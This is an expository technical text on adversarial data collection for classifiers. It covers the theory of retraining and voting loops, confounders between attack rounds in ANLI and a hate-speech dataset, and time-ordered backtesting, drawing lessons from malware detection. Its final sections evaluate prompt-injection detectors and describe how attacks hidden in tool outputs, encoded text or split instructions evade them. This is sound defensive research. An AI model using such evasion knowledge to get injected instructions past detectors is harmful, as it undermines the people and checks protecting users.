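The final prediction for each input is the majority vote of all the models. The aim is an error rate on $P$ well below $\varepsilon$. A classifier that is 95% accurate can still be poor in practice if the cases that matter are in the other 5%.

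#### A perfect learner never repeats an error

If $\varepsilon = 0$ and the learner can represent the correct classifier, its model makes no errors on the training mix, so any errors must be on inputs that the mix lacks. The annotators find all of those inputs and add them, and every later model classifies them correctly.

No two models therefore share an error. A majority vote of three models is always correct, because it could be wrong only if at least two of them were wrong about the same input. The guarantee for individual models is weaker. Their error sets don't overlap and together can't exceed 100% of inputs, so at most ten models in the whole sequence can have an error rate above 10%, but the latest model might be one of them.

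This is the worst case for predicting attacks. The process that generates the attacks never changes, yet every round has a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, from every other round.

#### Three rounds with an imperfect learner

Real learners make some errors on their own training mix. To keep the algebra short, suppose that the starting data come from $P$ itself. The first model then has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. The second model's training mix is half starting data and half attacks on the first model, so

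$$\tfrac12 P(E_1)+\tfrac12 P(E_1\mid E_0)\le\varepsilon .$$

Neither term can be negative, so $P(E_1\mid E_0)\le 2\varepsilon$, which means that at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the old attacks still work. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, retraining defeats at least 90% of them, and the total variation distance between the two rounds is at least 0.9.

The third model's mix has three equal parts, which gives $P(E_2\mid E_0)\le 3\varepsilon$ and $P(E_2\mid E_1)\le 3\varepsilon$. The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong together. Adding up the three pairs gives

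$$\varepsilon\cdot 2\varepsilon+\varepsilon\cdot 3\varepsilon+2\varepsilon\cdot 3\varepsilon=11\varepsilon^2 .$$

The notation $O(\varepsilon^2)$ means at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The bound is 2.75% for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and 0.11% for $\varepsilon = 1\%$. When $\varepsilon$ is above about 9%, the bound is higher than $\varepsilon$ and gives no guarantee.

The guarantee also weakens if the starting data differ from $P$. Shirali and colleagues measure this difference, $\Delta$, by how much two classifiers' rate of disagreement can change between the two distributions. The bound grows by $8\varepsilon\Delta$. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this adds four percentage points, which more than cancels the guaranteed improvement.

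#### Why further rounds may not help

Running more than three rounds does not guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon^2/8$. For any number of rounds from three upwards, and any weights in the mix or the vote, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the vote's error rate is at least that high. The learner must be able to label a certain number of inputs in any way, though a similar result holds for much simpler learners.

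In the construction for $\varepsilon = 5\%$, there are 3,200 equally common inputs, and every model gets 40 of them wrong. One of the 40 is the same for every model, and the other 39 are new each time. Annotators report the shared input in every round, but it makes up only 1/40, or 2.5%, of each round's attacks. The learner is allowed 5% error on its mix, so it can keep getting this input wrong indefinitely. Because every model gets it wrong, no voting rule can correct it, and the error rate stays at 1/3,200, or about 0.03%.

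Eventually the models would run out of new inputs to get wrong. But after 40 rounds, at least one old round makes up no more than 2.5% of the mix. The next model can get that entire round wrong again, along with the persistent input, and still have an error rate of no more than 5% on the mix. Shirali and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a model trains on new data. In this construction, it happens because the old attacks count for less and less, even though they are still in the training data.

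The two results match only in the power of $\varepsilon$, and their constants differ by a factor of 88. The lower bound also describes a worst case, in which the learner makes the least helpful errors its allowance permits. A luckier sequence of models could do far better. Hardt's group was therefore right to claim only that progress "can stall after a few iterations" in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems).

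#### Label noise

So far every input has had a correct label that annotators can identify. Now suppose that a share $\delta$ of inputs have random labels, because annotators disagree or make mistakes. Any two-label classifier, however good, gets half of these inputs wrong on average, so they continue to appear among its errors.

The effect is large even after one round. Take $\delta = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$. The first model errs on 2.5% of inputs because of noise and on at most another 1% for other reasons, so at least 71% of the "attacks" on it are inputs with random labels. The next training mix is half attacks and half starting data, so at least 38% of it is noise, up from 5%. Shirali and colleagues prove that noise remains a substantial share of the mix for a number of rounds proportional to $\delta/\varepsilon$. Models trained on such a mix can get worse on ordinary inputs.

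Real data shows signs of this. Phang and colleagues filtered two NLI test sets in which five people had labelled each example. The stronger the model used to filter, the less those people agreed about the remaining examples. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Bowman adds that common collection interfaces make it easy to skew subjective calls away from the target model's answer. For example, a writer who sees the model answer "neither" has a reason to decide that a borderline case is a contradiction.

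Shirali and colleagues' loop has no verification step. ANLI's collection process had one, and a later expert review found few doubtful labels, so label noise probably doesn't dominate that dataset. Hate speech labels are harder to verify because people disagree more about what counts as hateful.

#### Voting in two layers

If three rounds and a vote reduce the error from $\varepsilon$ to about $\varepsilon^2$, one could treat the whole procedure as a single, better learner and repeat it. Shirali and colleagues analyse this hierarchical design. Three models vote, annotators look for errors in the vote, and three more models train on a mix that includes those errors. This continues until there are three votes, which a final vote combines. The three-model blocks have to run one after another, because annotators working on them separately might find the same weaknesses.

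The design reaches an error of $O(\varepsilon^3)$, rather than the $\varepsilon^4$ that squaring the error twice would give. The models in the later blocks are still ordinary learners with an error allowance of $\varepsilon$, and they get the first vote's failures wrong with a probability proportional to $\varepsilon$. The second layer therefore contributes only one more factor of $\varepsilon$. A worst-case construction with an error of $\varepsilon^3/2$ shows that this design cannot achieve a better power.

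The constant is also much larger, at 543, which matters in practice:

| Learner's allowance $\varepsilon$ | Guarantee after one vote ($11\varepsilon^2$) | Guarantee after two layers ($543\varepsilon^3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.75% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 0.44% | 0.43% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.05% |

Above about 2%, the more elaborate design has a worse guarantee than the simple one. Below that, its guarantee is better, but it takes nine rounds of annotation instead of three. A third layer would take 27 rounds. The longest experiment Shirali and colleagues knew of, by Wallace and colleagues, ran for 20.

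#### Simulations

Shirali and colleagues simulated the simple loop on two standard datasets to find out whether bad sequences occur outside a proof. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a random subset of 50,000 examples from SNLI, an older NLI dataset. They first trained a small neural network on each dataset, reaching 73% accuracy on the images and 68% on the NLI examples. They then kept only the examples that this network had classified correctly, which guaranteed that a perfect solution existed. In each round, they trained a new network of the same design and gave more weight to the examples it misclassified.

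They repeated this 100 times for 25 rounds each on the images, and 50 times for 20 rounds each on the NLI data, with different random starting points. On average, the vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets.

They also checked whether the runs failed for the reason the proof suggests. Early in each run, they took the examples that two models both got wrong and measured how many of these the vote also got wrong. In the worst-case construction, the vote gets all of them wrong. This measure's correlation with the vote's final error was 0.46 for the images and 0.68 for the NLI data. The vote's own error at the same early point was not significantly correlated with its final error (0.18 and −0.27). So errors that several early models share seem to be a better warning sign than a high error rate, although the measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between runs on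 the images and just under half on the NLI data.

The networks were tiny by current standards, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and nobody wrote new attacks. The simulations show that the loop can stall even when the example isn't contrived, but they are weak evidence about where it would stall for a large language model.

#### Which idealisations matter

Shirali and colleagues assume that annotators find every error, in the right proportions. This strengthens their negative results, because if perfect annotators can't get past the barrier in the worst case, real ones can't either. But it weakens their positive results, because real annotators find only a limited sample of errors, probably tilted towards the easiest to find. Three real rounds may therefore achieve much less than the theorem guarantees. Shirali and colleagues also assume that the learner's error allowance stays constant,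 but it may grow as the training mix fills up with hard cases.

The guarantee applies to the vote, but the annotators in the simple loop attack only the newest model. The guarantee for that model weakens with every round because ordinary data make up a smaller share of its training mix. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the error limits for the first three models are 5%, 10% and 15%. The theorem about votes doesn't help a company that retrains and deploys a single model. If the company deploys the vote instead, attackers will look for errors in the vote.

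The theory measures success by the average error on $P$. This is its most important simplification for security, because someone trying to get past a filter doesn't draw inputs at random. In the construction with 3,200 inputs, the vote is wrong about only one, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. The theory also keeps $P$ fixed, which rules out attacks that were not already among the possible attempts.

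### Why more old attacks don't close the gap

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) study what happens when attackers gain new options. They work with images and describe an attacker by a threat model, a rule for which altered versions of each input the attacker may use. The developers train against a source threat model $S$, but the real attacker's threat model, $T$, contains everything in $S$ and more.

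Let $L_N(f)$ be the expected loss of a model $f$ when an attacker picks the worst version of each input that threat model $N$ allows. Developers measure $\hat L_S(f)$, the loss on their own sample of data under the threat model $S$ they test against, but they will face $L_T(f)$, the expected loss under a future threat model $T$. The gap, $L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)$, is the sum of two parts. The sampling part, $L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)$, arises because the sample is finite, and it shrinks as developers collect more examples. The threat-model part, $L_T(f)-L_S(f)$, would remain even with infinitely many examples, because it is the difference in loss under two different attackers.

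One can split the gap between attack rounds in the same way, with $X_0$ in place of $S$ and $X_1$ in place of $T$. In the example with number tricks, word games and double negations, the retrained model's true accuracy on round-one attacks is 88%. A test on 100 fresh attacks from that round would estimate this accuracy with a standard error of about three percentage points, and a test on 10,000 would reduce the error to a third of a point. The larger sample wouldn't reduce the 88-point gap between the model's accuracy on round-one attacks and its accuracy on round-two attacks, which is 0%.

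The split holds for a given model, but adding training data changes the model. Fifty round-one attacks would include about six double negations, while 5,000 would include nearly 600, which might be enough for the model to learn from. More old attacks can therefore help against a kind of attack that was rare among them. If that kind was absent, they help only if training on other kinds also improves the model on that one.

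Dai and colleagues found that how well robustness carries over to new attacks varies greatly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with small changes to the pixel values, then tested it against an attacker who could use either those changes or one additional type. To address this, they penalized the model during training according to how far its internal features moved when an attacker altered an image with the original type of change.

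| What the attacker can use | Accuracy, ordinary training on attacks | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the changes used in training | 66.65% | 67.38% |
| Also recolouring | 66.52% | 67.30% |
| Also changes of the same type, twice as large | 34.72% | 40.74% |
| Also slight spatial distortions | 0.76% | 34.40% |
| All types tested | 0.33% | 11.77% |

Adding recolouring made almost no difference, but the model failed almost completely against spatial distortions. Its score of 66.65% on the attacks it had trained on did not predict this difference. The penalty helped a great deal against distortions, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.49% to 85.21%.

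The penalty has a theoretical basis. Dai and colleagues prove that the threat-model part is at most a constant times the amount by which the model's features can move under $T$. Developers can't measure that movement, but they can measure the movement under $S$. If a fixed function of the movement under $S$ bounds the movement under $T$, reducing the first also lowers the bound on the second. Such a function doesn't always exist. For example, if $S$ contains only unaltered images, no features move under $S$, however much they move under $T$. Dai and colleagues prove that the function exists for linear features and certain pixel changes, but they don't know whether it does for neural networks in general. They also warn that their bounds can be quite loose.

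The division into two parts is easier to apply than the bound to text that people write freely. An image attack starts from a given picture and stays close to it, so it is possible to list, or at least search, the versions an attacker may use. Nobody can do this for the hypotheses a person might write about a premise. Later rounds also don't contain the earlier ones in the way that $T$ contains $S$, because most of the old attacks no longer work.

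Developers can instead accept that new attacks will get through at first, and shorten the time until the model can resist them. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes a defence for when researchers discover new types of attack one after another. In the paper's example, a company has already deployed a model trained against pixel changes when someone publishes an attack based on spatial distortions. The company then needs a quick update that stops the new attack without losing robustness to pixel changes.

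## Working out what changed between two rounds

Researchers rarely change only the model between two attack rounds. They also bring in new source texts, hire more writers, rewrite the instructions or add checks. If a retrained model then scores lower on the later round, any of these changes could be the reason, and researchers can easily attribute too much of the drop to the attackers' skill.

### Seven things to record

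It is safest to list the differences before looking at any scores. For each round, the list should cover:

1. The target model: its design, its training data, and whether writers faced one copy or several.
2. The source texts that writers worked from.
3. The writers: who they were, and whether they had attacked earlier models.
4. The instructions and pay, including hints, bonuses and the number of tries.
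5. The validation rules: how many people checked an example, and what happened when they disagreed.
6. The proportion of each label.
7. The permitted kinds of edit: whether writers composed new texts or altered existing ones, and whether they saw the model's answers while doing so.

Anything that stayed the same can't explain a difference in scores. The next step is to work out how each change would have affected the scores on its own.

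### Adversarial NLI

ANLI dates from 2019, and its target models were far weaker than today's, so only the differences in its scores between rounds matter here. Nie and colleagues trained the first target on SNLI and MNLI, two older NLI datasets. For later targets, they added FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa copies | Several RoBERTa copies |
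| Target's training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source texts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to articles |
| Premises | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Tries per premise | 5 | 10 | 10 |
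| Training examples labelled "neither" | 42% | 46% | 41% |
| Verified model errors, as a share of attempts | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

Pay rose as the rounds got harder. The verification rule stayed the same, and verifiers agreed with writers about equally often (86%, 85% and 84%). The test sets contain equal numbers of the three labels, so changes in the training data's label proportions don't directly affect them.

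Even the limit on tries could change the error rate a lot. Nie and colleagues treat a falling error rate as a sign of a better model, provided the writers and texts are comparable. But the limit doubled between the first two rounds. Suppose half the premises yield a successful attack on the first try and the other half never do. Against the same model, writers would succeed once in every six attempts (16.7%) with a limit of five, and once in every eleven (9.1%) with a limit of ten.

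Real premises don't divide so neatly, and the RoBERTa models probably were harder to fool. Comparing round 2 with the Wikipedia part of round 3 is fairer, because both had the same limit, source and type of target. The rate fell only from 8.1% to 6.9% between them, and retraining may well explain this smaller fall.

#### The original scores

The table gives accuracy in percent on each round's test set. Guessing would score 33%. "Older data" means SNLI and MNLI, and an asterisk marks the kind of model that writers attacked in that round.

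| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, older data | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT, older data and round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT, older data and rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT, older data and rounds 1–3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa, older data | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, older data and FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa, older data, FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 |
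| RoBERTa, older data, FEVER and rounds 1–2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* |
| RoBERTa, older data, FEVER and rounds 1–3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet, older data, FEVER and rounds 1–3 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

XLNet, which has a different design and was never a target, still scores 19 points lower on round 3 than on round 1. Attackers adapting to stronger models could have caused this drop, but so could selection alone, since attempts that fool a RoBERTa model are probably harder for most models than attempts that fool BERT. The new source texts may also have contributed.

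About 17 of the 19 points of the drop came between rounds 1 and 2, when the texts still came from Wikipedia. BERT trained only on the older data scored almost the same on rounds 2 and 3, though it was already below chance and had little room to fall. So the new texts probably aren't the main cause of the drop. The switch from BERT to RoBERTa is a more likely cause, but the number of copies, the limit on tries and the pay changed at about the same time.

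The BERT rows also measure carry-over directly, because BERT wasn't a target after round 1. Adding the first round's training data raised BERT's score by 3.7 points on round 2 and 0.5 points on round 3. Adding the second round's data then raised its round 3 score by 4.1 points. With test sets of this size, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 0.5-point gain could easily be noise.

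Training data from the same round helped much more. Round 2 data raised BERT's score on round 2 by 12.6 points, and round 3 data raised its score on round 3 by 12.7 points. Carry-over to the next round was thus about a third as large, and it left BERT at roughly chance level. (BERT trained on the older data and round 1 is also essentially the baseline that Sinha and colleagues later tried to improve with synthetic attacks.)

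For RoBERTa, adding round 1 data made almost no difference on round 3 (22.4% before, 22.0% after). This is weaker evidence against carry-over, because the round 3 writers attacked models closely related to RoBERTa.

### Did writers change their tactics?

Williams and colleagues found that number tricks halved in round 3. Writers may have moved on to other tactics, but the new source texts could also explain the drop.

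The kind of text makes a large difference. Number tricks account for 39.7% of examples based on Wikipedia, 17.2% of those based on news, 10.5% of those based on how-to articles and 3.5% of those based on fiction. Williams and colleagues warn that the type of text probably has a large effect on their results.

Their figures are detailed enough to separate the two explanations. The three development sets contain 2,200 Wikipedia examples, of which about 873 turn on numbers. The first two rounds account for 408 and 385 of these, which leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, or 40%. The same subtraction works for the other kinds of reasoning:

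| What the example turns on | Round 1 (all Wikipedia) | Round 2 (all Wikipedia) | Round 3, Wikipedia | Round 3, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 41% | 39% | 40% | 16% |
| Basic inference | 31% | 41% | 42% | 52% |
| Working out references | 25% | 29% | 33% | 26% |
| Tricky language | 30% | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58% | 63% | 73% | 62% |

The share of number tricks didn't fall on Wikipedia texts. The drop in round 3 comes from the other texts, which contain fewer numbers. Nie and colleagues' word counts support this, with numbers appearing in 72% and 73% of the premises in the first two development sets and 42% in the third.

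The change of texts explains only some of the changes between rounds. Basic inference became more common between rounds 1 and 2, when all premises came from Wikipedia. Between rounds 2 and 3, the share of Wikipedia examples that depend on outside facts rose from 63% to 73%, but the share across all texts barely rose. So new texts can hide a shift in tactics as well as create the appearance of one.

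Small differences in these shares mean little, because the standard error with 200 examples is about three points and the tagging is partly subjective. When a second expert re-tagged 300 examples, they agreed with the first on 72% of decisions about the broad categories, compared with 50% expected by chance.

#### The same tactic can get harder

Successful number tricks became rarer after round 1, even though their share of all successful attacks hardly changed. Multiplying that share by the verified error rate gives roughly 7.5 successful number tricks per 100 attempts in round 1, 3.1 in round 2 and 2.8 in the Wikipedia part of round 3. The share held steady because most other tactics also succeeded less often.

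The number tricks that still succeeded were also harder. ALBERT, another model that attackers never targeted, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.74 on the first round's number examples, 0.57 on the second's and 0.56 on the third's. Its training data covered all three rounds, with the least from the first, so too little training on later number tricks can't explain the drop.

For number tricks on Wikipedia, the proportion stayed the same but the examples changed. The common-tactics reading is based on the opposite assumption.

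### The hate-speech rounds

Vidgen and colleagues collected their four rounds between September 2020 and January 2021. Every target was a RoBERTa model of the same size, and annotators earned £16 an hour, but much else changed between rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
| Target's training data | 11 public datasets | Adds round 1, repeated 5 times | Adds round 2, repeated 100 times | Adds round 3, once |
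| Instructions | Use your own creativity | Use assigned tactics, such as rhetorical questions | Adapt hateful content found online | The same, about an assigned group |
| People checking each original entry that fooled the model | 1 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Hateful entries | 65% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Paired edits | None | Half of entries | Half of entries | Half of entries |
| Entries that fooled the target | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

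Ten annotators worked for twelve weeks, and ten more joined for the final four. Annotators in the first round attacked a model and fooled it with more than half of their entries, although Sinha and colleagues describe that round as not adversarially generated. The data not written as attacks are the 468,928 entries in the public datasets used to train that model.

The first round lacks paired edits, which are small rewrites that reverse an entry's label. One common edit changed the target of an insult from "black people" to "the local council." Since the two versions share most of their words, a model that reacts only to an abusive phrase gives both the same answer and gets one of them wrong. Annotators had no feedback from the model while editing, so the edits, which make up half of each later round, weren't tailored to the model as the original entries were.

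#### Test entries from unseen annotators

About half of each test set comes from annotators whose work doesn't appear in the training or development data. Vidgen and colleagues adopted this rule after an experiment with round 2. Their model had done well when the same annotators supplied training and test entries, but its performance dropped substantially when the researchers kept some annotators' entries out of the training data.

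One reason may be that some annotators used templates, repeating a sentence and changing only the group it named. Vidgen and colleagues banned this after round 2. The final target model scored about 7 points lower on the round 2 test set than on the development set, which contains no examples from unseen annotators. In rounds 3 and 4, the gap was less than 2 points.

ANLI also has test examples from writers who contributed nothing to the training data. RoBERTa trained on older data scored 31.4% on these examples and 31.1% on the full test set. After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% on these examples and 53.7% on the full set. Nie and colleagues call the difference in scores negligible, but some of what the model learned from the attacks may have been the habits of particular writers. Learning those habits would help against later rounds only if the same people, or people with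 the same habits, wrote them.

#### Scores by training and test round

The scores below are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the two labels. A perfect score is 100. Each label's F1 score combines how often the model is correct when it assigns the label with the share of texts deserving the label that receive it.

| Training data | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
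| Public data (round 1 target) | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 (round 2 target) | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1–2 (round 3 target) | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus rounds 1–3 (round 4 target) | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

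Adding the first round's attacks lowered the score on round 3 by 3 points and left the score on round 4 unchanged, but adding the second round's attacks raised the score on round 4 by 14 points. Someone who looked at only one of these comparisons could conclude that carry-over doesn't exist or that it is large, depending on which one they saw.

Rounds 2 to 4 share several features that round 1 lacks, including paired edits and equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries. Either could explain the better carry-over. The label proportions seem to have played some part. Vidgen and colleagues also used HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests for hate-speech detectors. After training on round 1, which is 65% hateful, the model got 91% of the hateful test cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones. It had done better on the harmless cases before that training.

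The weight given to round 1 also mattered. When Vidgen and colleagues added the round 1 data once instead of five times, the score rose by about 1 point on round 3 and 2.5 points on round 4. The same round 1 attacks could appear slightly harmful or slightly helpful, depending on how heavily they were weighted in training.

Training on a round's own data also did not always give the best score on that round. On round 4, the model trained only on round 2 scored 5 points higher than the one trained only on round 4. This would be surprising if every new round had required new knowledge. The round 2 model may have benefited from cleaner labels. On original entries, agreement between annotators was 0.815 in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

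Vidgen and colleagues attribute the lower scores on later rounds to annotators becoming more skilled and writing harder attacks. Lower agreement also complicates this explanation, because models will score lower on texts whose correct label is less certain, even if the attackers are no more skilled.

#### Adjusting for a different mix

One can sometimes correct for a change in composition between rounds. From round 2 to round 4, subtle or implicit abuse, which fools models more often than open insults do, rose from 15% to 29% of hateful entries. The share of hateful entries that fooled the target model rose from 29.7% to 31.7%, but given the change in composition, this may not mean the later model was worse at recognising hate.

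Applying round 4's error rate for each type of hate to round 2's mix of types gives an overall error rate of 28.8%. So with the mix held constant, the error rate fell slightly instead of rising. This correction accounts only for the types that annotators recorded, and it can't show whether the subtle abuse in round 4 was harder than the subtle abuse in round 2.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

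Neither dataset can show how much of the difference between rounds came from attackers adapting. To find out, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time:

- To measure the effect of the texts, the same writers would attack the same model using Wikipedia and other sources. Round 3 of ANLI comes close, since both kinds of text faced the same targets. Scoring an unrelated model separately on the two parts would show whether one is harder.
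- To measure the effect of the target's design, writers assigned at random would attack BERT and RoBERTa models with the same training data, using the same premises and the same limit on tries.
- To measure the effect of retraining, different groups would attack the old and retrained versions in parallel, as in the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues.
- To find out whether writers have become more skilled, researchers would bring back the first target at the end, under the original rules. If experienced writers fool it more often than newcomers do, and they aren't simply the more talented writers who stayed on, they have learned something.
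- To find out whether writers have changed tactics, someone would tag failed attempts as well as successful ones. If number tricks are just as common among all attempts as before but succeed less often, the model has changed and the writers haven't. ANLI's training data already include failed attempts, so this would need no new attacks.
- To isolate the effect of paired edits, researchers would train one model on original entries and another on edits, then test both on each kind. Vidgen and colleagues suggest experiments of this sort as future work.

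Another round doesn't help identify the cause of a difference if it changes several things again. Kiela and colleagues began a fourth round of NLI attacks with premises from a more varied set of Wikipedia articles and a target that combined two model designs. Both changes make the data more diverse, but a difference between the third and fourth rounds could come from either.

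## Testing on attacks already collected

The cheapest way to measure carry-over is to use attacks that people have already written. Developers train a model on attacks from before a chosen date, then test it on attacks from after that date. Forecasters call this backtesting. However, information about the later attacks can easily leak into the model, and most leaks make the model look more robust than it is.

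### The procedure

1. Fix the boundary between past and future before looking at any scores.
2. Remove later attacks that are near-copies of earlier ones, and keep each writer's work on one side of the boundary.
3. Train only on the past. This also covers decisions that don't look like training, such as which model to use, when to stop, and how heavily to weight the attacks.
4. If the model is a detector, choose its decision threshold (the score above which it blocks a text) on past data, and then freeze it.
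5. Score each later round separately, and report false alarms on harmless texts next to the share of attacks caught.
6. Repeat the test with control models, which received the same amount of extra ordinary data, the same amount of extra training, or attacks from shuffled rounds.

The right choice in step 2 depends on what the test is meant to measure. Real attackers reuse old attacks, so a detector should get credit for stopping ones it has already seen. But if copies stay in the test set, the score mixes memory of old attacks with robustness to new ones, so it is best to report results on the copies separately. It is best to do the same for attacks by writers who return in a later round.

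### Time order: lessons from malware

Malware detection researchers ran into this problem earlier. In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues re-tested published detectors on 129,728 dated Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Developers had usually evaluated such detectors by cross-validation, which splits the data at random into, say, ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. A detector tested this way has trained on apps newer than some of those it is tested on, and usually on at least one member of every malware family in the test set.

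Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless examples must come from the same time.
- The share of malicious examples in the test data must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

The table shows the malware F1 scores, from 0 to 1, of two well-known detectors. Only the last row follows all three rules.

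| Training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split (cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on newer apps, test on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Breaking the third rule can hide the whole decline. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test data, the time-ordered scores were 0.94 and 0.96. But a classifier that labels every app as malware would score 0.95 on the same test data, because it would find all the malware and be right 90% of the time.

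The second rule is easy to break with attacks on language models. Benchmarks often combine recent attacks with emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A classifier can separate the two by recognising old office email, without learning anything about attacks.

To summarise a detector's decline over $N$ test periods, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under the curve of its scores over time:

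$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{N-1}+\tfrac12 s_N}{N-1} ,$$

where $s_k$ is the score in period $k$. Over 24 months, this was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a third detector based on deep learning. Going by the best published scores, MaMaDroid would have looked like the strongest of the three. The average hides some detail too, since Drebin beat the deep-learning detector for the first few months. With only three or four attack rounds, there is little reason to average at all.

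The size of the drop doesn't transfer directly to attacks on language models. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) again found large drops on 259,230 Android apps spanning five years, but its Windows and PDF data changed less over time. The malware samples also weren't selected for having fooled a particular model, unlike the texts in an attack round.

### Near-copies and shared origins

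Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built 5,441 synthetic prompts from templates and trained a detector on them. The detector was 100% accurate on a random split. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training (encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages), accuracy fell to 75.5%. Labeling every prompt an attack would have scored 66.0% on that test. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. This overlap probably accounts for only part of the difference, because the second test also contained new types of attack.

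Copies also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a test set has 1,000 attacks that are variations on 50 originals, and a detector treats all variations of an original alike. The test then contains about 50 independent results, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points instead of 1.6. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) deals with this by sorting near-copies into "lineage groups" and choosing the detector's threshold on groups held out from training. Near-copies can be hard to spot if they look different. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that all the prompts in one published attack set made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so it replaced the set with one containing 850 different requests.

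Removing copies isn't enough if the training and test attacks still come from the same source. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) evaluated PIGuard, a published detector, on the benchmarks BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code, and AgentDojo, which hides them in the data that an AI agent's tools return. At a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

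PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The 95.1% score excludes the attack texts that appeared in them, and including those texts would have raised it only to 97.9%. The unseen attacks came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of document, which seems to have been enough for a high score.

Conversely, PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack texts in another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the texts inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had seen and 55.8% of the ones it hadn't, though the second figure rests on only nine attack texts. So a search for shared attack texts can miss the most important similarity, which in these tests was the form of the whole input.

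Which detector looks best can therefore depend on the benchmark. The rankings of Liu's fifteen detectors on BIPIA and AgentDojo had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

### Training rounds against test rounds

A backtest's results fit in a table with one row per training set and one column per test round. The accuracies below are made up. Every model starts from the same ordinary data, and none was a target in any round.

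| Model | Added training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 40% | 35% | 33% |
| B | Ordinary examples, as many as round 1 has attacks | 42% | 38% | 36% |
| C | Round 1 attacks | 60% | 43% | 37% |
| D | Round 1 and 2 attacks | 62% | 58% | 45% |
| E | As many attacks as C, drawn at random from all rounds | 52% | 50% | 46% |

Comparing models within a column shows the effect of training. Differences along a row also reflect how difficult each round is. Model C drops from 60% to 37%, but model A, which was not trained on any attacks, also drops.

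Only the cells for rounds later than the training data measure carry-over. On round 2, model C beats model A by 8 points. Model B gains 3 of those points from extra ordinary data, so training on the attacks adds the other 5. On round 3, training on the attacks adds only 1 point. It adds 18 points on unseen attacks from round 1, so a bit more than a quarter of the benefit carries over to round 2.

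Model D scores 8 points higher than model C on round 3, but this comparison needs its own control, trained with as many extra ordinary examples as round 2 has attacks. The cells for earlier rounds show whether a model has forgotten old attacks, and model D has not.

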